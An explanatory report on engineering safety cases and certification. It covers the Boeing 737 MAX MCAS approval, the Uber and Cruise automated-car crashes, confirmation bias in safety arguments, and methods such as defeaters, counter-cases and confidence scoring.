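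The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were also under pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Under Boeing's procedures, they were supposed to try to settle a problem inside the company before taking it to the FAA. The engineer who asked about the single sensor was one of these representatives, but the FAA never heard about the question. The House committee found four cases in which representatives on the MAX failed to act in the FAA's interest, though not all of them broke FAA rules.

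Keeping more decisions at the FAA would not have been enough. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787. It called this regulatory capture, and Japan's parliamentary commission made the same charge against the country's nuclear regulator after Fukushima.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This matters more for the report's judgements about motives than for its technical findings, many of which the international team and the NTSB had reached separately.

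### The twelfth derivative

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, and the FAA approved it partly based on its predecessor's approval. The rule for derivative aircraft requires the manufacturer to show compliance with the regulations only for the changed parts and any parts the changes affect.

The angle sensors were outside this scope because Boeing had not changed them and MCAS did not affect how they worked. But MCAS made their failure much more dangerous. On the previous model, a false reading could confuse the pilots with warnings, while on the MAX it could also make MCAS move the tail. Boeing reused its old assumptions about how crews would handle a faulty sensor, much as the Nimrod's safety case repeated claims about an aircraft that had since changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to examine "areas affecting a change" as well, which would have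 included the sensors.

The FAA also allowed Boeing to leave out a modern crew alerting system, which helps pilots decide which warning to deal with first. Manufacturers had commonly fitted one to new designs since 1982, but Boeing argued that adding one to the 737 would be impractical and too expensive.

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the differences between the MAX and the previous model small. It wanted pilots of the previous model to move to the MAX after "Level B" training, which can be a computer course and needs no simulator. At a meeting in 2013, employees warned that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. Boeing later told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name and called it new. The committee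 accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software from the FAA, but criticised how the company had presented it.

On 30 March 2016, about three hours after senior managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot who sent the request knew about it.

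The FAA had worried that many small differences might together require more training. Boeing answered that the guidance did not require anyone to consider the cumulative effect, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience with the previous 737, but the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight had gone straight to the MAX.

### Between the crashes

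On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. Neither this order nor Boeing's bulletin from the day before mentioned MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on 10 November.

That December, an FAA risk analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of 30 to 45 years, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and relied on the pilot procedure while Boeing worked on new software.

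The argument for keeping the aircraft in service was that the danger would be low during the few months before the fix. But the estimate of 15 crashes was for a fleet that would eventually number thousands, and the second crash came in less than five months, when only a few hundred were in service. This could have been bad luck, but it suggests that the estimate was too low or that the procedure protected less than the FAA expected.

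The FAA had reason to doubt such procedures. After the 2005 Helios Airways crash, it required 737 crews to put on oxygen masks when an altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector later watched an airline crew hear the warning and leave their masks off. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that after a fatal crash the FAA should accept only 10% to 25% of the risk it would normally allow while waiting for a fix.

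The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after other countries had done so. It allowed flights again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading.

### The case for delegation, and the other causes

Aviation authorities commonly delegate safety assessment to manufacturers because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. Delegation has also coincided with an excellent safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which did not oppose delegation in principle, noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and that American airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years. This record shows that delegation is compatible with safe flying, but better engines, training and air traffic control also contributed to it, and it provides little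 evidence about the safety of a new function on a new aircraft.

Maintenance contributed to the Lion Air crash. The photographs meant to document the mechanic's sensor repair showed a different aircraft. The FAA later closed the Florida firm that had rebuilt the sensor. A better entry in the maintenance log might have helped the next crew. Some people also blamed a lack of pilot skill, although the captains in both crashes had more than 5,000 hours on 737s.

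These failings help to explain why the crashes happened on those particular days, but they do not justify the assessment. It was meant to establish what would happen when a sensor failed and a crew responded slowly, both of which were foreseeable.

### The reform law, the door plug and restored delegation

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on critical or novel design features. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and supervisors can be fined for interfering with these employees' work. These provisions address most of what went wrong with MCAS, although the FAA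 still needs enough engineers to apply them.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after take-off from Portland. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts that should have held the plug were missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Better assessment of the design would not have prevented this production failure, and any safety assessment that assumed the bolts were fitted was wrong for this aircraft.

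An expert panel required by the 2020 law had begun work before the accident and reported the following month. It found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to protect the people who acted for the FAA, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them, for instance through decisions about pay.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back a different power from Boeing, the right to issue the certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It did so for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, and that September it let the company issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. The FAA can then compare the defects that each group finds. These inspections check whether Boeing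 has built an aircraft to the approved design, so they cannot reveal a false assumption in the design itself.

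## Uber and Cruise: safety arguments for automated driving

Boeing relied on pilots to correct its software within seconds, and Uber relied similarly on a test operator when it tested automated cars on public roads. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), went further and ran cars with no operator inside. On 2 October 2023, one of its driverless taxis ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

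### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

Uber had fitted its own sensors and driving software to a Volvo. The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, which left ample time to stop. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
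|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

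Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not detect that the object was moving steadily across the road. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Even that might not have helped, because its predictions did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could predict such a path only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

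Uber knew that people crossed there. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had trained them for this hazard with motorised dummies but had not designed its software to handle it.

When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently and needlessly. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in 18 months. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually.

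A rough calculation shows what this rule gave up. The car was doing 19.3 metres per second and had about 22 metres to go. With immediate braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force, its speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 8 metres per second,

or 18 mph. It actually hit her at 39 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber fixed the interference by changing the frequency of its radars.

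### The operator as the last safeguard

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

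That order of blame is debatable, because Uber had designed the software to leave emergencies to a person. A safeguard that is absent a third of the time can reduce missed hazards by only about a factor of three. Research had long shown that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times under computer control. Uber itself had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, although it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. In autumn 2017 it had nevertheless cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

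Uber's automated driving division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them. By late 2019 it had received 16, while 62 developers held testing permits in California alone.

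Uber submitted its self-assessment in November 2018 and resumed testing a month later, with two people in each car, a camera that detected inattention, and a top speed of 25 mph. It had removed the braking delay and made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

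In 2019 Uber also published a framework for a safety case. Its top claim was that the cars were acceptably safe to operate on public roads, supported by claims that they were proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The framework separated driving well in normal conditions from staying safe when something fails. In Tempe, Uber had left staying safe during a failure to the operator. The framework listed what Uber would have to show, but outsiders could not judge whether a particular car met the claims without seeing the evidence.

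### A "minimal risk" manoeuvre with a person under the car

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the Cruise crash from a technical report that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both moved off on green, and a woman walked across the road ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. While she was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane before it reached her. She stopped in the next lane, where the Nissan hit her and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi could have narrowly avoided her if it had braked the instant she re-entered its lane. It braked about half a second later and struck her at 18.6 mph.

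The taxi stopped with the woman underneath it. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped the second time only because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

The software had classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise said the software would have kept the taxi where it was after a frontal impact. Cruise also found that a map error had kept the software from detecting that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

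The taxi pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", which California defines as a low-risk condition that a vehicle resorts to when its automated driving system fails. Cruise's design relied on a car being safer at the kerb than standing in traffic. That is usually true after a breakdown, but after a collision it depends on where the injured person is. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a car should not move until its software has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, and that a brief wait for remote staff was justified. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already dragging the injured woman.

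*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed the quick departure in response to complaints about stranded taxis blocking streets. The published evidence does not settle whether it did. If it did, Cruise introduced a rare but much more serious danger in order to reduce a frequent nuisance.

Cruise needed to anticipate only that a collision could leave a person close to the car and out of the sensors' view. The exact sequence of events was unusual, and Cruise employees called it an "insane hypothetical". Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to investigate.

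### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the taxi and omitted the Nissan. Staff kept telling reporters that the taxi had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman, even after senior communications staff knew that it had moved again.

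Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection spoiled the video in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to NHTSA or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Notes from a preparatory meeting show that a company lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue". Cruise also left it out of the written reports due to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then described the dragging in its 30-day report and recalled 950 vehicles.

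Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead them. Ten months later Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The admission makes the law firm's conclusion look lenient, although it concerned the written report, so the firm may still have been right about the meetings. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, it interviewed no regulators, and, as Smith (2024) pointed out, its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

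Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. It also paid NHTSA $1.5 million, and California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500, according to EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, and NHTSA closed its investigation because Cruise no longer had any cars on the road.

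### Safer than human drivers on average

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case".

Cruise counted it as the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. (NHTSA later counted three such injuries, possibly over a different period or set of vehicles.) Suppose none of those miles had involved a death. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the death rate is 3/5,000,000, or one in 1.7 million miles. The NTSB gives 36,560 American road deaths for 2018, when people drove about 3.2 trillion miles, or one death per 88 million miles. Cruise's record was therefore compatible with a death rate more than 50 times the human one. Human drivers would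 also have covered five million miles without a death about 94% of the time. To show from deaths alone that its cars were no worse, Cruise would have needed about 264 million miles without one.

Uber's experience in Tempe was even weaker evidence. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so a perfect record would still have been compatible with a rate as high as one fatal crash in 16,700 trips. Those trips also tested the software together with the people supervising it, and many took place when each car still had two supervisors.

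More miles would narrow these bounds without solving a second problem, which is that an average can hide a situation the car handles terribly. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers cause one serious injury per million miles in ordinary traffic and an automated car causes half as many. Once in ten million miles, someone ends up under the car. A human driver then makes the injury much worse one time in 100, and the automated car does so every time. The totals per million miles are

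humans: 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001

automated car: 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6.

The car is 40% safer overall but 100 times worse when a person is underneath it. Fixing that fault would prevent about a sixth of the serious injuries the car causes.

The average death rate still matters, because if automated cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, keeping them off the road until they are perfect will mean that more people die. This is a good argument for allowing them, but a poor one for leaving a known fault in place. Suppose Cruise had grounded 950 cars for a week, each of which would have driven 100 miles a day, and human drivers had covered those 665,000 miles instead. At the human death rate, the expected number of extra deaths would have been below 0.01, even if Cruise's cars never killed anyone.

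The choice of comparison also affects the result. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it is a modest achievement. Koopman complained that Exponent kept changing its standard. He said Exponent relied on the machine's precise predictions to explain why it accelerated towards a pedestrian, but then pointed out that a human could not have braked in time either.

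### UL 4600 and current practice

Koopman had earlier led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary standard for automated vehicles that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. A developer that follows it writes a safety case for the whole vehicle and has it independently assessed. The standard contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also calls for measurements that test the safety case's assumptions once the cars are in use. It sets no maximum crash rate, so a developer cannot comply just by showing that its cars have a low average crash rate. A weak argument can still pass if the assessor accepts it.

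Aurora, which bought Uber's automated driving division, published a safety case framework in 2021 with the same five headings as Uber's. In 2023 Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, described its approach, which combines crash statistics with analysis of hazards and of how the cars behave in particular situations.

Waymo's statistics are much stronger than Cruise's were. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is good evidence about serious injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because even zero deaths over that distance would be compatible with a death rate about twice that of human drivers.

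In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses with their warning lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 cases, some of them after Waymo had tried to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt, so the fault did not appear in the injury statistics. It became known because the buses had cameras and the district complained.

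In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make safety self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. When NHTSA revised its reporting rules in 2025, it still required companies to report crashes rather than submit a safety case. Since July 2026 California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the DMV a record of dangerous driving that has not yet injured anyone. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average human driver.

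## Confirmation bias in safety arguments

The day after a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian, the company's managers cited the fleet's overall record and kept the cars on the road. People working on the Nimrod's safety case thought the aircraft was "safe anyway". Both may be examples of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and believe evidence for what one already thinks. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage this bias because the people who write them set out to prove that a system is safe.

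### Bias without a motive

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, describes a task that Peter Wason devised in 1960. The experimenter gives people the numbers 2-4-6 and asks them to work out the rule behind them. They can propose other triplets and learn whether each one fits. People typically guessed a rule such as "successive even numbers" and tested it with more even numbers, such as 8-10-12. If the real rule was "numbers increasing in size", every such triplet fit, and they never discovered their mistake. Trying 1-2-3 would have revealed it, because that triplet fits the real rule but not their guess.

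The people in these experiments had nothing to gain from the wrong rule. In motivated reasoning, which Nickerson treats as a form of confirmation bias, a person wants a conclusion to be true and unwittingly favours the evidence for it. Commercial interest need not involve bias, because a company can knowingly leave out contrary evidence, as BAE Systems did when it kept quiet about the Nimrod's open hazards.

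An argument can also become one-sided through simple error. Before Challenger's last launch, managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals, which hid the effect of cold. The engineers who opposed the launch did not correct this, although including flights without seal damage would have strengthened their case, so a bias towards launching cannot explain their oversight.

These causes need different remedies. A list of possible doubts can help an engineer who has not thought of them, but it will not stop a company from hiding what it knows. The causes are hard to tell apart in a finished document. The false leak rate in the Nimrod's safety case could have come from bias, from haste, or from someone copying a figure without checking it.

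Another psychologist, Wetherick, raised a similar problem with Wason's task in 1962. A person who tries 3-5-7 may hope to confirm "numbers increasing by two" or to rule out "even numbers", and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone. Similarly, a reader can't tell from a list of passed tests whether the engineers were trying to make the system fail.

### Leveson's argument

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses the term "safety case" narrowly, for an argument for why a system is safe. The first two steps below come from her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*. In a 2014 email she wrote that her concern about confirmation bias arose in the review process, and the last two steps spell out how the bias could do harm there:

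1. It is always possible to find evidence that a system is safe, whether it is or not.
2. People who set out to prove that it is safe concentrate on this evidence.
3. Reviewers start from the authors' argument and tend to miss what the authors missed.
4. Errors therefore survive that a search for danger would have found.

She concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument for its safety. She would rather they require developers to carry out specified tasks, including hazard analysis, as an American military standard does.

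Leveson exaggerates when she writes that the Nimrod inquiry placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had prepared the Nimrod safety case, and wanted to keep safety cases. But Leveson's argument about confirmation bias does not depend on the Nimrod example. Habli and colleagues, who develop safety case methods themselves, consider the risk of this bias a credible criticism.

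### What authors look for

Evidence of safety is easy to find, even for a dangerous system. NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions before it lost Challenger. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an email discussion among safety engineers, White (2014), who had written several safety cases, accepted that safety case writers start out intending to argue that a system is safe. But he replied that "you can only make a claim that the evidence supports". This rules out claims with no evidence, but helps little when there is evidence on both sides, as there was with the shuttle's seals.

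Experiments support Leveson's claim that people with a conclusion to prove look mainly for evidence in its favor. Nickerson reports that once people have taken a position, they mainly try to defend it. In a mock trial, jurors who used the evidence selectively to build one story were more confident in their verdicts than jurors who weighed both sides. In another study, many people rated one-sided arguments higher than two-sided ones. Openly discussing doubts may therefore make a safety case better but less convincing to readers.

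It is less clear how strongly confirmation bias affects engineers. They usually begin a safety case with a hazard log, which is a list of ways the system could hurt people, so they aren't only looking for evidence that the system is safe. BAE Systems' engineers had listed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the Nimrod, but they failed to investigate it properly. Telling them to search for danger might not have changed that.

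### What reviewers inherit

Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at the University of Bielefeld, doubted that safety cases make reviewers any more biased. In the same email discussion, he pointed out that an assessor always receives documents containing arguments and evidence, whether or not the rules call them a safety case (Ladkin, 2014). He knew companies that presented the same argument for the same equipment both to civil aviation authorities and under safety case rules. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration accepted a false assumption about pilots without any formal safety case, which supports his view.

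Leveson (2014) went too far in claiming, in another email discussion titled *NYTimes*, that a prescribed process "is not subject to confirmation bias" because the company does not choose what to tell the regulator. Les Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, objected that under any system a developer gives evidence to a regulator and can select the facts. Boeing followed a prescribed process and took its pilot response times from official guidance. A compulsory task can make people look where they otherwise would not, but someone still has to interpret what they find.

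Leveson's example of a failed review involved a new standard for air traffic control. Experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and vetted it, yet her team easily found important cases missing from it. But Leveson also blamed the experts' methods of analysis, which were based on the assumption that accidents happen only when components fail. Reviewers who had learned the same methods could have missed the same cases without being biased.

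Ladkin also objected to the term "confirmation bias", which he would reserve for cases where someone acts on a belief, sees nothing to contradict it, and then believes it more strongly. In his view, accepting a safety case because it is long and because honest people worked hard on it is a different bias. Leveson replied that his definition differed greatly from the accepted one, and Nickerson's broader use of the term supports her.

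Ladkin thought a charge of bias was hard to defend if the belief turned out to be true. Jones (2014), another participant, answered that all the turkeys on a farm suffer from confirmation bias, "including the one that is pardoned". Jones is right, because the bias lies in how a person treats the evidence, whether or not the system turns out to be safe.

Ladkin's more practical complaint was that the rules are vague. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, lets developers reuse software that has proved reliable in service if they have "adequate documentation", but few people know what counts as adequate. Assessors then come under pressure to accept weak evidence. Clearer requirements would help with or without a safety case.

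Peter Wilkinson, who helped design Australia's offshore safety regulator, accepted the point about bias. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he wrote that bias was why the British and Australian offshore systems rely so heavily on rigorous challenge by the regulator. Such challenge works only if the people doing it can find the flaws in a safety case.

### Fallacies in three real safety cases

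According to Ladkin, one study found that confirmation bias had no effect on people's ability to detect logical fallacies. Even if this is right, detecting fallacies is only part of a reviewer's job. A careful reader can spot a bad inference, but not evidence that the author left out.

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers look for bad inferences in real safety cases. The reviewers agreed on 29 fallacies in a plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe, 14 in a study of a single European air traffic system, and two in a Swiss proposal to bury radioactive waste in clay. Both air traffic documents were preliminary, and the reviewers judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

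The reviewers often noticed different things. In the study of a single air traffic system, one found ten fallacies and the other eight, with only four in common. The second reviewer had therefore caught 40% of what the first one caught. If the second reviewer caught 40% of all the fallacies, the total would be

8 ÷ 0.4 = 20,

which is six more than the two found together. This estimate is rough, because some fallacies are easier to see than others and the reviewers may have disagreed about what counts as one. Still, a single careful reader probably misses a lot.

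Greenwell and colleagues sorted the fallacies that they thought likely in safety arguments into 33 types. Several of these types also fit the accidents.

| Fallacy | What goes wrong | Similar reasoning before an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing from ignorance | Lack of contrary evidence counts as proof | No great earthquake on record off Fukushima |
| Fallacious composition | Safe parts supposedly make a safe whole | Separate checks of the Nimrod's fuel and hot-air systems |
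| Oversimplification | Nobody shows that a model fits the real system | Crater, the debris model for Columbia |
| Irrelevant premise | A true statement does not support the claim | Experienced workers had applied Columbia's foam |
| Ignoring counter-evidence | The argument leaves known contrary evidence unanswered | The Nimrod's stated leak rate |

One list of fallacies in safety arguments leaves out wishful thinking because authors hardly ever put it in writing. An engineer is unlikely to write that a system must be safe because the company needs to sell it. Such a list can therefore help a reviewer find bad reasoning, but it seldom shows why the author reasoned badly.

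### How a diagram can flatter an argument

Many authors draw their safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a kind of tree diagram. Claims go in boxes, evidence goes in circles, and arrows connect each claim to whatever supports it. This helps a reader see which evidence belongs to which claim.

In the plan for closer vertical spacing, a diagram uses four boxes to support the claim that there was enough direct evidence for the design of the pilots' training. Greenwell and colleagues found that only one was relevant. The other three stated that the planners had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the training was good. But all four boxes look equally solid in the diagram, so the claim looks stronger than it would with only the relevant one.

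A tidy tree can also look complete. Every branch ends in evidence, so a reader sees no gap where a missing hazard should be.

BlackBerry QNX, which sells software for safety-critical systems, says there is some evidence that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. An author can do the same in ordinary prose, but a GSN diagram poses a particular danger because it makes weak and strong support look alike.

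### Putting a number on confidence

Some researchers have tried to solve this problem by calculating how confident a reader should be in the top claim. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested 12 such methods. They report counterexamples for nine, in which the calculation gave an implausible answer. They had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

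One common fault was that a high score could hide missing evidence. Suppose a safety case covers 21 hazards, and the team has complete confidence that it has controlled 20 of them but no evidence at all about the last. A method that averages the scores gives

20 ÷ 21 = 95%,

even if the last hazard could kill everyone on board. If the team had grouped the 20 well-controlled hazards into four, the average would be 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, although neither the system nor the evidence had changed. These figures are invented, but Graydon and Holloway found both problems in published methods.

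The judgements that go into these calculations are also unreliable. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When a student rated the same step twice, the ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point. The evidence for another method was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did.

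Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the calculation on part of an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out serious cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to be true. If they are independent, 95% confidence in each gives only

0.95⁷ = 70%

for the whole. To reach 95% overall, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, which the researchers thought very hard to achieve. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim might make it easier. They found that the work of producing the numbers could improve a safety case even when the numbers themselves were doubtful.

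### Challenging a single claim

The main alternative to scoring an argument is to attack it. For example, a reviewer could attack the claim in the hypothetical gas heater's safety case that its carbon monoxide sensor fails at most once in every 100 times it is needed.

The engineers first state how this claim controls a risk: if the sensor works, the gas stops before anyone is poisoned. As Hawkins recommends, they treat the claim as a proposal and challenge it before basing anything else on it.

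Next, the engineers list their reasons for doubt, or defeaters, which Hawkins divides into two kinds. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a batch of returned heaters with dead sensors. An undercutting challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the supplier tested the sensor in clean air, so the test is weak evidence that it works in a dusty workshop. This challenge does not show that the sensor fails there.

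The engineers then deal with each doubt in turn. To settle the doubt about dust, they test sensors in dusty air. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 trials without a failure would support the claim. If the sensor fails one time in ten, they have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of seeing at least one failure in the first 30 trials. They would then have to fit a filter, choose another sensor or accept a higher estimate of the risk. If they cannot settle a doubt, they record it for the person who decides whether to sell the heater.

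A team with many doubts has to choose which to address first. Barrett and colleagues suggest considering how likely each doubt is to be right, how much it would damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve.

Finally, a different team writes a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. Counter-cases are part of Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The second team might argue that the heater will poison people in ventilated workshops and look for ways this could happen. It might discover that dust sets off false alarms and that annoyed users tape over the sensor. The first team missed this because it had asked only whether the sensor would work.

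If the second team tries hard and finds nothing, that is better evidence of safety than another test that everyone expected the heater to pass. Nickerson makes the same point about the number puzzle. The second team will also be biased, towards finding danger, so the decision maker needs to read both arguments.

### Whether the remedies work

Hawkins demonstrated his method on an insulin pump, and Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a fragment of an AI safety case. These examples show that people can follow the steps, but not that those who do find more flaws than ordinary reviewers.

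Nickerson describes an experiment that gives the counter-case some indirect support. People who had not thought of reasons against their own view could produce them when explicitly asked. This suggests that an engineer may know about a weakness but mention it only if doing so is part of the job.

In a more practical example from Leveson, analysts who had no part in promoting a new American missile defence system looked for ways it could launch a missile by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these cases, every component worked as intended. This is good evidence that a determined search for danger can find what earlier work missed. But the analysts also used a new hazard analysis method that Leveson had developed, so it is unclear how much their independence contributed.

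Software might make such searches cheaper. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) proposes using it because manual reviews require expensive expertise. Barrett and colleagues used AI models instead of an expert panel to estimate how likely particular defeaters were to be true. Other people can repeat the procedure and read the models' reasons, which is often impossible with a human expert's private judgement. But models with similar training may share blind spots, and repeating an estimate does not make it accurate. Barrett and colleagues still wanted people from outside the company to search for defeaters.

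Greenwell and colleagues planned trials of their list of fallacies that would compare reviewers who had the list with reviewers who did not. The same design would be a fair test of counter-cases and of defeaters that an AI model proposes. It should also count false alarms, because if a model produces 500 doubts about a heater, reviewers could miss the one about dust.

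## Independent assessors and regulators: what they caught and missed

Someone who finds a flaw in a safety case also needs a way to get it fixed. An outside challenge is most likely to succeed when the reviewer is independent of the people who wrote the case, has no stake in its approval, knows enough about that kind of system to recognise a bad argument, and can see the evidence behind the report. Someone also has to have the power to stop the project if the reviewer objects.

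Reviewers in earlier accidents and scandals often met some of these conditions but not others.

| Reviewer | What the reviewer had | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Competence and access | Independence |
| Northern Territory officials at Montara | Power to refuse a well plan | Competence |
| Defence scientists on Ajax | Competence and independence from the manufacturer | Power |
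| Japan's new nuclear regulator at Hamaoka | Independence and power | Access to the rejected earthquake simulations |

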